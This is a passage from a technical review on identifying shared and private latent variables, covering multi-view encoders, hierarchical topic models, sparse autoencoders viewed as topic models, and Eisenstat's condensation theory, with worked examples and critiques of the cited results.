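### Noisy views

The theorem also assumes that every view fully determines its latents. Two older definitions of what two variables have in common, which Karakasis and Saad (2026) contrast in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, show how much this assumption matters. Peter Gács and János Körner counted only what each variable can determine on its own. Aaron Wyner instead measured how much information a latent must carry to make the two conditionally independent.

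Two thermometers that measure the same temperature with independent, normally distributed errors illustrate the difference. No encoder can extract the exact temperature from one reading, and two encoders that each see a different reading will always agree only if their outputs are constant. The readings therefore have no common information under Gács and Körner's definition, although the temperature is a common latent in Wyner's sense. Yao and colleagues' theorem covers latents that each view reveals exactly, like the topic in the three-token data, but not the unknown bias of a repeatedly flipped coin.

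Some results do allow noise. In *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, Han, Matthes and Shen (2026) study views that are each an unknown invertible function of a linear mixture of shared latents plus private noise. They train encoders to make their outputs correlate as strongly as possible across views, which is a nonlinear version of canonical correlation analysis. With three or more views, this recovers the directions that correlate across all of them, up to a rotation, and removes private variation. The main theorem assumes that all the latents are normally distributed.

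### Keeping private information

Training encoders to agree does not reward them for keeping private information. If a blood test does not reflect a fracture, an encoder trained to match X-rays with blood tests performs best when it ignores the fracture, however important it is to the patient. Researchers often use contrastive learning, which pulls together the outputs for two views of the same item and pushes apart the outputs for different items. Pushing them apart prevents all outputs from becoming identical, but shared latents are often enough to tell items apart. The encoders in the second theorem of Yao and colleagues do keep all the information, because they must be invertible, but the theorem does not guarantee how they arrange the private part.

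Shared-private autoencoders give private information a place of its own. For each view, one encoder produces a shared code sₖ, another produces a private code pₖ, and a decoder Dₖ reconstructs the view from both. A typical loss has three parts:

Σ ‖xₖ − Dₖ(sₖ, pₖ)‖² + mismatch between the shared codes + dependence between sₖ and pₖ

The reconstruction error prevents the model from discarding private information but doesn't determine which code holds which information, so information can leak from one code to the other. In the three-token data, each token carries 2 bits, and the topic accounts for 1 of them. A private code with room for 2 bits can store the whole token, including the topic, and the decoder can then ignore the shared code. Limiting the private code to 1 bit would prevent this, but the analyst would have to know in advance how much information is private. Private information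 can also leak into the shared code if the penalty for mismatches is too weak.

The dependence penalty is meant to stop leakage, but a penalty on correlation alone can miss it, for example when the shared code is z and the private code is z². A penalty on every kind of dependence also removes real dependence between private and shared latents. Suppose the private latent is p = s + e, where s is shared and e is independent of s. The pairs (s, p) and (s, e) carry the same information, but only e is independent of s, so the model will return e instead of p. According to Karakasis and Saad, recovering private latents that depend on the shared ones is still an open problem, since the existing guarantee requires full independence.

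Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, replace independence with causal assumptions. Shared latents may influence private ones but not the reverse, and the causal links between latents of different views must be sparse. Each view must also have no latents in common with at least one other view, so the result does not apply when there are only two views and they share latents. Under these and some technical conditions, they prove that individual shared and private latents are identifiable, not just blocks of latents.

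In simulations with three and four views, their method achieved an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the method of Yao and colleagues. But the two methods scored nearly the same on a measure of how well individual outputs match individual latents. Their method scored 0.63 with three views and 0.69 with four, while Yao and colleagues' method scored 0.62 and 0.70. These experiments provide little evidence that the stronger guarantee improves separation in practice.

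### Learning concepts by comparing classes

Labels can provide structure when each item has only one view. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) assumes that latent concepts generate images and that the distribution of each concept depends on certain classes. For example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles have "ocean" and "shell". A table of zeros and ones records which classes have which concepts. Because classes are groups of items, the pattern in this table is closer to a concept's support than to its scope.

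Their first theorem compares two classes, here sharks and turtles. It applies to the models with the fewest links between classes and concepts among those that fit the data. In these models, the estimates of the concepts found only in sharks do not depend on any of the turtles' concepts, and vice versa. "Predator" and "sleek body" may still be mixed with each other, because comparing sharks with turtles does not separate them.

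Separating every concept takes more varied classes. For each concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one has that concept and the rest together cover all the other concepts. A third class of sleek-bodied animals that are not predators would isolate "predator", because turtles and the new class together have all the other concepts. Isolating "sleek body" would take another class, of predators without sleek bodies.

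Zheng and colleagues also prove that the table of classes and concepts is identifiable, apart from the order of the concepts, even when the classes are too similar to separate every concept. If all dog breeds bark and have fur, for example, comparing breeds cannot separate barking from fur.

In simulations, the method recovered concepts better when the classes met the diversity condition than when they did not. Zheng and colleagues also applied it to five image datasets, where it found concepts such as the sleeve length of a pullover and the heel height of a boot. These datasets have no list of true concepts to compare with, so this part of the evidence depends on whether the changes in the images look meaningful.

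### Using sparse connections instead of extra views

Even without labels or separate views, knowing which latents affect each observed variable can help recover the latents. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, prefer the model with the fewest connections between latents and variables. Suppose x₁ depends only on z₁, and x₂ only on z₂, for a total of two connections. Stirring the latents, as in the coffee cup example, would make both variables depend on both latents, for a total of four, so the preference for fewer connections rules it out. If both variables had depended on both latents from the start, stirring would add no connections, and the ambiguity would remain.

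For three variables, the latents fall into the seven regions of a Venn diagram, one for each possible scope. The theorem guarantees that each region's latents are identifiable as a block and that the pattern of connections is identifiable up to relabelling. The data and the preference for fewer connections determine the scopes, so the analyst doesn't have to list them in advance. But the function that generates the data must be sufficiently nonlinear, so the result does not directly cover sparse autoencoders, whose decoders are linear.

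Sparse autoencoders also penalise how active the latents are on each input. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* compares this penalty with the penalty on connections by adding each to three kinds of image model on three datasets. The penalty on connections did best on a standard disentanglement score in eight of the nine combinations. With an autoencoder on a dataset of simple 3D shapes, for example, the score was 0.48 with no added penalty, 0.48 with the activity penalty and 0.58 with the connection penalty. Each result is an average of only three runs, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

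## How do topic models share topics among some documents and not others?

A topic model explains the words in a collection of documents using topics, which are probability distributions over the vocabulary. A finance topic might give high probabilities to "loan", "interest" and "bank", and a waterways topic to "river", "flood" and "bank". Factor models and multi-view encoders connect each latent to a set of measurements. Topic models can also connect each latent topic to a set of documents, and some arrange those sets in a tree.

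The standard model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It treats each document as the result of a random process that first draws the document's topic proportions, such as 70% finance and 30% waterways, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. For each word, the process then picks a topic according to these proportions and picks a word from that topic. A fitting algorithm infers the topics and proportions from the words. LDA's topics form a flat list, and any document can use any of them. The proportions are never exactly zero, so whether a document uses a topic is either a matter of degree or decided by counting the words that the algorithm assigns to that topic.

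### A tree of topics

Hierarchical LDA places the topics at the nodes of a tree and gives each document a single path from the root to a leaf. The document can only use the topics on its path. Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007), in *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies*, describe how the paths arise by imagining a restaurant with infinitely many tables. The nth customer to arrive chooses a table with these probabilities:

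P(occupied table i) = nᵢ / (γ + n − 1)
P(new table) = γ / (γ + n − 1)

Here nᵢ is the number of customers already at table i, and γ is a positive number that controls how often customers start a new table. Popular tables therefore tend to become more popular. In the nested version, each table has a card naming another restaurant, where everyone at that table goes the next evening and chooses a table again. The customers stand for documents and the restaurants for nodes of the tree.

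In a three-level tree, each document makes two choices. With γ = 1, five documents might take the following paths:

1. Document 1 has no occupied tables to choose from, so it starts branch A and leaf A1.
2. Document 2 joins branch A with probability 1/2. It is also the second arrival there, and starts leaf A2 with probability 1/2. The whole path has probability 1/4.
3. Document 3 would join A with probability 2/3, but instead starts branch B, with probability 1/3, and leaf B1.
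4. Document 4 joins A with probability 2/4. As the third arrival there, it joins A1 with probability 1/3, for a total of 1/6.
5. Document 5 joins B with probability 1/5 and B1 with probability 1/2, for a total of 1/10.

| Level | Topic | Documents that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Root | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Middle | A | 1, 2, 4 |
| Middle | B | 3, 5 |
| Leaf | A1 | 1, 4 |
| Leaf | A2 | 2 |
| Leaf | B1 | 3, 5 |

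Each topic's set of documents lies inside the set of the topic above it, and topics on separate branches have no documents in common.

Once a document has a path, the model gives it a proportion for each level and draws each word from the root, middle or leaf topic according to these proportions. Blei and colleagues fitted a three-level tree to 536 abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, and obtained 25 topics. The root topic consists of words such as "the" and "of". A middle topic has "algorithm", "time" and "problem", and a leaf below it has "graph", "vertices" and "edges". The abstract of a paper on the maximum-flow problem follows the path through these three topics.

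General words end up at the top because every path includes the root and the prior assigns a large share of each document's words to the upper levels. The root topic fits best if it contains words that all the documents use, and a middle topic fits best if it contains words useful throughout its branch. An upper topic does not summarise the topics below it, as it would in hierarchical clustering. An abstract about graph algorithms can take "algorithm" from an upper topic and other words from the graph topic, so there is little need for the graph topic to repeat "algorithm".

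### When the sets of documents are scopes

In a table with one row per document and one column per vocabulary word, these sets of documents are sets of rows, and they are the topics' supports. A topic's scope would be the set of words it makes likely.

The supports become scopes if each document counts as a single observed variable whose value is its entire text. Eisenstat treats the subjects of an experiment the same way. The collection is then one observation of many variables, and each topic's word distribution is a latent drawn once for the whole collection. In the example, the root topic has scope {1,2,3,4,5}, topic A has scope {1,2,4}, and A2 is private to document 2. Each document's level proportions are also private. But the paths are also latents, so these scopes hold only for a given assignment of documents to paths.

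A tree allows far fewer combinations of scopes than a general model. Any two scopes in a tree must be nested or disjoint, so a tree cannot include both {1,2} and {2,3}. A single tree over n documents therefore has at most 2n − 1 different scopes, out of 2^n − 1 possible ones.

The data alone cannot determine the order of topics B and B1, just as they cannot separate factors that affect identical groups of variables. The two topics have the same scope, so exchanging them, along with documents 3 and 5's proportions for them, leaves the probability of every word unchanged. Only the prior on the level proportions favours one order over the other.

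### Letting documents leave the path

Many documents belong to more than one branch of a topic hierarchy. *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Paisley, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of a sports website's report on an injured player and a medical journal's article on a sports injury. Both use sports and medical vocabulary, while other documents use only one of the two. The sets of documents about sports and medicine therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Hierarchical LDA has to copy the medical vocabulary under sports, copy the sports vocabulary under medicine, or create a blended topic. JIVE has a similar problem with factors common to two of three views.

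The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process solves this problem by letting each word follow its own path down a tree of topics. All documents share the tree, but each document has its own probabilities for the branches. At every node, a word either stops and is drawn from that node's topic or continues to one of the node's children. Suppose the report on the injured player has a probability of 0.8 for the sports branch and 0.2 for medicine, and a word that reaches either topic stops there with probability 1/3. About 27% of the words then come from the general sports topic and 7% from the general medicine topic. The rest come from more specific topics further down.

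One parameter controls how strongly a document's words keep to the same branches. As it approaches zero, all the document's words follow the same path, and the model reduces to the single-path version. Otherwise, separate branches can share documents, though every document that reaches a child topic still passes through its parent.

Each topic still has only one parent, which can also be too restrictive. *Pachinko Allocation* (Li and McCallum, 2006) considers a collection in which cooking often occurs with health, and health often occurs with insurance and drugs. It replaces the tree with a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops. One upper node leads to cooking and health, and another leads to health, insurance and drugs, so health has two parents. Each word starts at the root and moves down at random until it reaches the vocabulary, like a ball in a pachinko machine.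 LDA is the special case with a single layer of topics between the root and the words.

In the version that Li and McCallum tested, every upper topic connects to every lower topic, and the algorithm learns the strengths of the links. The upper topics produce no words of their own, so they represent combinations of topics that tend to occur together. In *Mixtures of Hierarchical Topics with Pachinko Allocation*, Mimno, Li and McCallum (2007) give every node its own word distribution, which brings back the shared vocabulary of hierarchical LDA. They also suggest a variant in which an upper topic has some private lower topics and shares others, but did not test it. Both models require the analyst to choose the number of topics. In *Nonparametric Bayes Pachinko Allocation*, Li, Blei and McCallum (2012) try to infer that number from the data.

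### Tests on newspapers and Wikipedia

Paisley and colleagues first compared their model with hierarchical LDA, the single-path model, on three small collections of abstracts. They scored each model by the average log probability it gave to held-out words. On 5,000 abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, their model scored −6.30, while the better of two algorithms for hierarchical LDA scored −6.50. This difference makes a typical held-out word about 21% more probable under their model. Their model also scored higher on 1,272 psychology abstracts, but the best hierarchical LDA result was slightly better on the 536 computer science abstracts, which are the shortest.

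Paisley and colleagues then fitted the model to 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million Wikipedia pages. The tree started with 20 topics at the top, 10 below each of these, and 5 below each of those, for a total of 1,220. One pass through the newspaper articles took about 20 hours on a desktop computer. On both collections, the model predicted held-out words better than LDA and a flat model that infers the number of topics from the data. They did not run hierarchical LDA at this scale, so these tests show an advantage over flat topic models but not directly over limiting each document to a single path.

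A newspaper article used about 12 topics on average, whereas a single path through a three-level tree would allow only three. The sports topic branched into individual sports and then apparently into teams, and foreign affairs into regions and then smaller regions or issues. The Wikipedia topics contained many more function words, which reveal little about a subject, than the newspaper topics did, although Paisley and colleagues had removed stop words (very common words) from both collections.

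### How stable and sensible the trees are

The fitting algorithm for hierarchical LDA usually finds the right tree when the data were generated by the model. Blei and colleagues simulated ten collections, each with 100 documents of 250 words, and recovered eight of the ten trees exactly. In one of the other two, the algorithm put a single document on the wrong path, and in the other it found a tree that was more probable than the true one given the limited data. The topics in these simulations had few words in common, and Blei and colleagues expect worse results for topics that are similar or contain words with several meanings.

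Real collections have no true tree to compare with, but researchers can check whether repeated runs agree. Mimno and colleagues fitted hierarchical LDA several times to 5,000 medical abstracts and found 7 to 13 middle topics and 85 to 106 leaves, so the size of the tree was fairly consistent. Stable scopes would require the same documents to end up together each time, which these counts don't measure.

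The size depends much more on the settings. A parameter of the prior on topics controls how many words each topic is likely to use. When Mimno and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.01, a value common in other topic models, the number of leaves rose from about 100 to more than 300. Similarly, for the *Journal of the ACM* abstracts, Blei and colleagues chose the settings of the 25-topic tree by hand and limited it to three levels. When they removed the limit on depth and estimated the settings from the data, the most probable tree had about 140 topics. Like the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the number of topics in a tree depends partly on the analyst's choices.

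The general-to-specific order of the topics comes partly from the texts and partly from the researchers' settings. In the three-level analyses, Blei and colleagues used priors that favoured many different words in upper topics and few in lower ones, and strongly favoured taking words from the upper levels. For the newspaper and Wikipedia trees, Paisley and colleagues set the starting topics by clustering a sample of documents, subtracting each cluster's average from its members and clustering again. They found that moderate changes to the model's parameters made little difference on Wikipedia, but they did not vary the starting clusters in that analysis.

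There is less evidence about whether readers find the trees sensible. Blei and colleagues compared their topics with ten random topics from an LDA model, which were mostly lists of function words. Much of this contrast would have disappeared if they had first removed such words, as LDA's users commonly do. Li and McCallum showed five people 25 pairs of topics, one from pachinko allocation and one from LDA, and asked which topic in each pair was more coherent and specific. A majority preferred pachinko allocation in 16 pairs according to the table of votes, although the text of the paper gives 19. The judges saw only lists of words, so they did not assess the links between topics.

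Comparing topics with known categories tests more directly how a model groups documents. On the medical abstracts, which came from 11 journals, the middle topics of hierarchical LDA had a mutual information of 0.26 with the journal labels, and the upper topics of Mimno and colleagues' model had about five times as much. A document's path can therefore look reasonable to a reader and still carry little information about an obvious division of the collection.

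### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

A topic model represents a document as a mixture of a few topics from a list, much as a sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, turn this resemblance into a derivation. They start with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces for whole documents or images, and propose that each embedding h arises as follows:

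1. Draw topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw a random number of contributions, which play the role of LDA's words.
3. For each contribution, choose a topic k according to θ, draw a direction near that topic's typical direction vₖ, and multiply it by a random positive strength.
4. Add up the contributions and some normally distributed noise with variance σ².

The next step is to let the contributions become ever smaller and more numerous while their total strength stays finite, and to let all the directions within a topic coincide. Writing zₖ for the total strength of topic k, the embedding becomes

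h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_K v_K + noise

Apart from the constant, the sum is a sparse autoencoder's decoder, with one feature per topic. The strengths can also be written as zₖ = sθₖ, where s is the sum of all of them. Given h, the most probable values of s and θ are those that minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² / 2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ

Here ĥ is the sum without the noise, β and κ are the parameters of the distribution of the total strength, and the αₖ are the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution. If κ and every αₖ equal 1, the last two terms vanish. Multiplying the rest by 2σ² gives the usual training objective, the squared error plus λ(z₁ + … + z_K), with λ = 2σ²β. The sparsity penalty is therefore a prior on how strongly the topics contribute, and it should be larger when the embeddings are noisier. For TopK autoencoders, Girrbach and Akata replace the penalty with a fixed number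 of active topics, which approximates inferring which topics are active.

The weakest step in the derivation is writing zₖ = sθₖ, which assumes that the realised strengths closely follow the proportions θ. Girrbach and Akata justify this assumption for large κ, but the final step sets κ to 1. At that value, a document with two equally weighted topics would get more than 90% of its total strength from one of them about 41% of the time. The training objective does follow from the simplified model, but that model is then a poor approximation to the original process.

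Even a correct derivation would not show that the data contain topics, because the same objective follows from a simpler model in which each zₖ is drawn independently from an exponential distribution, with no topic proportions. Many generative models can lead to the same loss function, so the loss cannot be used to determine which one describes a network's activations. Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes that combine to explain an embedding, and that single features may be poor tools for controlling a model. The derivation is compatible with this interpretation but doesn't establish it.

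### How good the topics are

Girrbach and Akata also built a practical topic model from sparse autoencoders with 3,072 features. After training, they estimated a word distribution for each feature and clustered features with similar words into 50 to 500 topics. They compared the model with eight neural topic models on five text collections, including film reviews and tweets, and three image collections with machine-written captions.

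A language model evaluated each topic by rating how closely its 20 leading words were related, from 0 to 100, and by trying to pick out a word from another topic mixed in with five of them. Random guessing would find that word about 17% of the time. The table gives averages over the collections, with the best competing model chosen separately for each score.

| Data and number of topics | Intruders found, autoencoder | Intruders found, best competitor | Rating, autoencoder | Rating, best competitor |
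|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 50 | 54.3% | 44.6% | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| Text, 500 | 40.5% | 31.8% | 71.2 | 59.6 |
| Images, 50 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| Images, 500 | 36.5% | 31.1% | 84.4 | 74.1 |

The advantage is clear for text and for large numbers of topics, but the intruder scores are nearly tied for 50 image topics. The autoencoder's topics were also less varied than the best competitor's on text and several competitors' on images. The scores show that merged features make readable topics, but not whether embeddings arise by the proposed process. None of the competitors was a hierarchical model.

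In another application, Girrbach and Akata counted how often each topic was active in four large image collections. Plants and animals were more common in ImageNet, whose creators balanced its classes, than in three collections from the web, while human interaction was less common. If each collection is treated as a view, these frequencies, like the variance shares in MOFA, measure how strongly a topic belongs to each view without assigning it to a definite subset of views.

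### What a flat model leaves out

The derivation assumes that topic strengths are independent given the proportions, and setting every αₖ to 1 makes all combinations of proportions equally likely under the prior. A "labrador" feature is then no more likely to occur with "dog" than with "hammer". In a hierarchy, however, a child feature occurs only when its parent does. Hierarchical LDA has a related dependence in its paths, since any document that can use a leaf topic can also use every topic above it.

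Merging features after training does not restore this dependence, because it only assigns each feature to exactly one group based on similar words. A parent feature would need its own direction and its own activation on each document. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that their derivation covers only independent features, and suggest extending it to hierarchical autoencoders. The training objective they derive penalizes the activations of both parent and child, and has no term that rewards a parent for being active whenever its child is.

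## When must two good models assign the same latents to the same subsets?

The methods so far identify latents and their scopes by restricting how the latents produce the data, for example to linear sums, smooth invertible functions or paths down a tree. Condensation, a theory Sam Eisenstat introduced in the 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, has no such restriction. It allows one latent for every nonempty subset of the observed variables, and rates each choice of latents by how efficiently they can be used to answer questions about the data. If two people's choices both score well enough, their latents must contain much the same information at much the same scopes.

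### One latent per subset

Let the observed variables be X₁, …, Xₙ. For every nonempty subset A of them, a model has a latent Y_A with scope A. Everything with the same scope counts as one latent, so two topics that appear in exactly the same documents are a single latent with two parts. Most of the 2^n − 1 latents are usually constant, so we can ignore them.

Under the reconstruction rule, the latents whose scopes contain Xᵢ must together determine Xᵢ exactly. In the three-token data, the topic T and the choice B₁ determine the first token. A model that contains only the topic breaks the rule, because the topic does not determine whether the word is cat or dog.

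Demski compares latents to tagged notebooks at an information desk, where all that matters is how much text the clerk has to carry. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. Copying the equations into each subject's notebook does no harm if a guest asks about one subject, but the clerk has to carry two copies if a guest asks about both. A separate notebook with both tags avoids this. Compressing the whole library into one volume would save shelf space, but the clerk would have to carry all of it to answer the smallest question. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski says that condensation adds "local relevance" to compression, meaning that typical questions require only a small part of the information.

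### The simple score and the conditioned score

A query is a nonempty set Q of observed variables, and it retrieves every latent whose scope overlaps Q. The simple score adds up the entropies of these latents:

simple score of Q = Σ H(Y_A), over all A that overlap Q

This assumes that the clerk must be able to decode each notebook on its own, which is stricter than necessary. Say that one latent is above another if its scope strictly contains the other's. A query that retrieves a latent also retrieves everything above it, so a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics always has the one on differential equations as well. The notebook on fluid mechanics can therefore rely on it. The conditioned score allows for this:

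conditioned score of Q = Σ H(Y_A | all latents above Y_A), over all A that overlap Q

The conditioned score is never higher than the simple score, because extra knowledge cannot raise entropy on average. Neither score can fall below H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the variables in the query, because the retrieved latents determine those variables. A model's excess on a query is its conditioned score minus H(X_Q).

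### Scoring the three-token data

The three-token source comes from Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026), which compares three models of it. The first stores each raw token at its own scope. The second stores the topic at {1,2,3} and each choice Bᵢ at {i}. The third stores the topic at {2,3} instead, so the latent at {1} must contain the whole first token to satisfy the reconstruction rule. The last column of the table adds a fourth model, with all four bits in a single latent at {1,2,3}. All figures are in bits.

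| Query | Joint entropy | Raw tokens | Topic at {1,2,3} | Topic at {2,3} | Everything at {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {2} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {3} | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {1,2} | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| {1,3} | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| {2,3} | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| {1,2,3} | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With raw tokens, a query about one token requires no extra bits, but a query about two requires reading the topic twice, and a query about all three requires reading it three times. With the topic at {2,3}, the model stores the topic twice, once in the latent at {2,3} and once inside the first token. It reads 1 extra bit for exactly the queries that need both copies. The single large latent is efficient only for the query about all three tokens. Storing the topic at {1,2,3} is the only one of the four choices that never requires extra bits.

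Queries about several variables at once are essential here. If guests could only ask about one token at a time, raw tokens would score as well as the model with the topic at {1,2,3}, and there would be no reason to separate out the topic.

The two scores agree for every model in the table. They differ for a model that stores the topic at {1,2,3} and also stores each whole token at its own scope. Its simple score for the query {1} is 1 + 2 = 3 bits, but its conditioned score is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, because a reader who knows the topic needs only 1 more bit to learn the token. This model is perfect by the conditioned score but not by the simple one.

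### When a perfect score is possible

A model is a perfect condensation if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every query. To see what this requires, let R stand for all the latents that a query Q retrieves. Since R determines X_Q, the entropy of R is H(X_Q) + H(R | X_Q). The amount by which the model overpays therefore splits into two parts:

conditioned score − H(X_Q) = (conditioned score − H(R)) + H(R | X_Q)

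Neither part can be negative. The first measures any dependence among the latents that the latents above them don't explain. The second measures the uncertainty about the latents that remains once the observed variables in the query are known. A perfect score requires both to be zero for every query, which gives the two conditions in Theorem 5.10 of Eisenstat's paper:

- Any single variable in a latent's scope determines the latent.
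- Once the latents above it are known, each latent is independent of all latents that are neither above nor below it. This is a Markov condition, in which latents of larger scope are the parents of latents of smaller scope.

The two conditions are necessary and sufficient. The three-token data satisfy both, because any token reveals the topic and the four coin flips are independent.

For many simple sources, no choice of latents satisfies both conditions. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips, and X₃ indicates whether they differ. Any two of the three variables are independent, so only a constant latent could be a function of both. A perfect model would therefore have no shared latents, and each variable would need a private latent of 1 bit. But this model would read 3 bits to answer a query about all three variables, whose joint entropy is only 2 bits.

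Another model stores X₁ at scope {1,3} and X₂ at scope {2,3}. It answers the query about all three variables with 2 bits, but it also reads 2 bits for the query {3}, where 1 would do. By symmetry there are two more such models, making four that each read 1 bit more than necessary on exactly one query. The four place their latents at quite different scopes, and which one reads the fewest bits on average depends on how often each query occurs. A perfect model reads the fewest bits for every query, so the frequencies don't matter.

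Demski traces such failures to negative interaction information, which arises when learning one variable increases the information that two others share. Here the first two coins share no information, but once we know whether they differ, either coin determines the other.

### What two perfect models share

Two perfect models can have different latents. In the three-token source, B₁ records whether the first token is the first or second word on the topic's list. Another analyst might list the tools as saw, hammer and leave the animals as cat, dog. The new B₁ is not a function of the old one, because the old "second word" becomes "first word" for tools but stays "second word" for animals. Anyone who also knows the topic can translate between the two versions.

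Theorem 5.15 shows that this is the only kind of disagreement possible. In any two perfect models of the same observed variables, each latent taken together with all the latents above it determines its counterpart in the other model, also taken together with everything above it. In symbols, if Y_{⊇A} stands for all of a model's latents whose scopes contain A, then Y_{⊇A} and Z_{⊇A} are functions of each other for every A. The argument for A = {1,2} has three steps:

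1. X₁ determines Y_{⊇{1,2}}, because any variable in a latent's scope determines it. The latents of the second model whose scopes contain 1 determine X₁, and so they determine Y_{⊇{1,2}} too.
2. For the same reason, the latents of the second model whose scopes contain 2 determine Y_{⊇{1,2}}.
3. By the Markov condition, these two sets of latents are independent once the latents they have in common, Z_{⊇{1,2}}, are known. Two independent sources can both determine something only if there is nothing left to determine. Z_{⊇{1,2}} must therefore determine Y_{⊇{1,2}}.

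Exchanging the models gives the other direction, and adding one variable at a time extends the argument to larger scopes.

The theorem is most informative about latents of large scope. No latent has a larger scope than the one at {1,2,3}, so in the three-token data any perfect model must contain the topic there, up to relabelling. The theorem is trivial for the smallest scopes, such as {1}. In every perfect model, the latents whose scopes contain 1 together carry exactly the information in X₁, so they must agree.

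Perfect models of the same data also have the same amount of information at each scope. Any two have equivalent sets of latents at and above any scope A, and equivalent sets strictly above it, so Y_A adds the same entropy to the latents above it in both. Every perfect model of the three-token data has 1 bit at {1,2,3}, 0 bits at each pair and 1 more bit at each single token.

This does not contradict the rotational ambiguity of factor analysis. In the earlier example with one variable in each of two views, we could not tell from the data whether a private factor belonged to A or to B. In one version, only B determines the shared factor, and in the other, only A does. Neither version is a perfect condensation, so the theorem does not apply.

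### Nearly perfect models

Suppose that, whatever the topic, each token in the three-token source now has probability 0.1 of being "crane", which names both a bird and a machine. One token then leaves an average of 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the topic, two leave 0.01, and three leave 0.001. The model with the topic at {1,2,3} uses exactly this many extra bits, so it is nearly perfect.

Theorem 6.8 covers such cases. Let W be a latent of one model. Choose any groups of observed variables G₁, …, G_m, and let C be all the latents of the other model whose scopes overlap every one of these groups. In essence, the theorem states that

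H(W | C) ≤ H(W | X_{G₁}) + … + H(W | X_{G_m}) + Markov errors

The left side is the uncertainty about W given only the latents in C. Each term on the right except the last is the uncertainty about W given only one group of observed variables. The Markov errors are conditional mutual information terms that measure how far the second model's latents violate the Markov condition, and they are zero if it holds exactly. Taking each variable in W's scope as its own group recovers the argument for perfect models.

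Larger groups can tighten the bound on the uncertainty, but they can also add latents to C. Take W to be the topic in the crane example, and suppose the other model satisfies the Markov condition. If the groups are {1}, {2} and {3}, the uncertainty is at most 0.3 bits, and C contains only the latent at {1,2,3}. If the groups are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, the uncertainty is at most 0.03 bits, but C also includes the latents at the three pairs. The topic is therefore almost certainly somewhere among the shared latents, but the bound is weaker on whether all of it is in the latent at {1,2,3}.

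### Almost perfect condensation

A single observation leaves many latents highly uncertain. Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag that holds equal numbers of two kinds, one with an 80% chance of heads and the other with a 20% chance, and then flips it many times. The kind of coin affects every flip, but one flip reduces the uncertainty about it only from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, while ten flips reduce it to about 0.07. A model with the kind of coin as its top latent therefore uses 0.72 bits more than necessary on a query about a single flip, even though this is almost certainly the right latent.

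In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat therefore defines a weaker standard. Fix a number k and a small error ε. A model is an almost perfect condensation if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a limited number of latents.
2. Any group of observed variables that includes more than k members of a latent's scope determines the latent, with at most ε bits of uncertainty.
3. For any two sets of latents that each include everything above their members, the mutual information between the sets is at most ε once the latents they have in common are known.

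Such a model is also well separated if, for any two different scopes, at least one contains more than k variables that the other lacks, with an exception for private latents. This rules out pairs of latents whose scopes are too similar to tell apart using the data.

Eisenstat describes three results without giving proofs. If two almost perfect condensations of the same data are both well separated, their latents match one to one. If only one is well separated, the latents of the other fall into groups, and each group matches one latent of the well-separated model. If neither is well separated, a small set of latents in each model still determines any latent in the other.

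Eisenstat gives the example of dice drawn from a bag, each with an unknown bias. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of several dice. The latents are the biases, plus a private latent for the outcome of each observation. Ten dice form 45 pairs, so throwing each pair ten times gives 450 observations, and each die has a scope of 90. Any two dice share ten observations, which leaves each with 80 that the other lacks, so the biases are well separated for any k below 80. If two dice always appeared together, their scopes would be identical, and the pair of biases would be a single latent.

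A low conditioned score is a stronger requirement than these conditions. If a model's score exceeds its lower bound by at most ε on every query, then H(R | X_Q) is also at most ε. Any single variable in a latent's scope must therefore nearly determine the latent, whereas an almost perfect condensation may need more than k of them. The first part of the excess also bounds the Markov errors, so they are small too. The example of the coin from the bag shows that a model can meet these conditions without having a low conditioned score. Eisenstat notes that the new conditions lack a clear connection to compression, the original motivation for the scores, and would like to unify the two.

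### Where one-to-one matching fails

A random walk is a sequence of positions, each one step up or down from the last with equal probability. Given the position at any step, the earlier and later parts of the walk are independent. Eisenstat uses this independence to build a model from a binary tree. The latent at the root is a copy of the position at some cut point, and its scope is the whole walk. The cut divides the walk into two intervals, each with its own cut point and latent, and so on down to single steps. The Markov condition holds exactly for any choice of cut points.

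Two such trees with different cut points agree about the walk, but no latent in one corresponds to a single latent in the other. In a walk of 100 steps, one tree might have its first cut at step 50 and another at step 47. The position at step 50 has an entropy of about 3.87 bits, and knowing the position at step 47 only reduces this to 1.81 bits. Knowing positions from lower layers of the second tree, such as those at steps 49 and 51, leaves only half a bit. In general, a few latents from the same layer of the second tree and the layers slightly below it determine a latent of the first tree fairly well.

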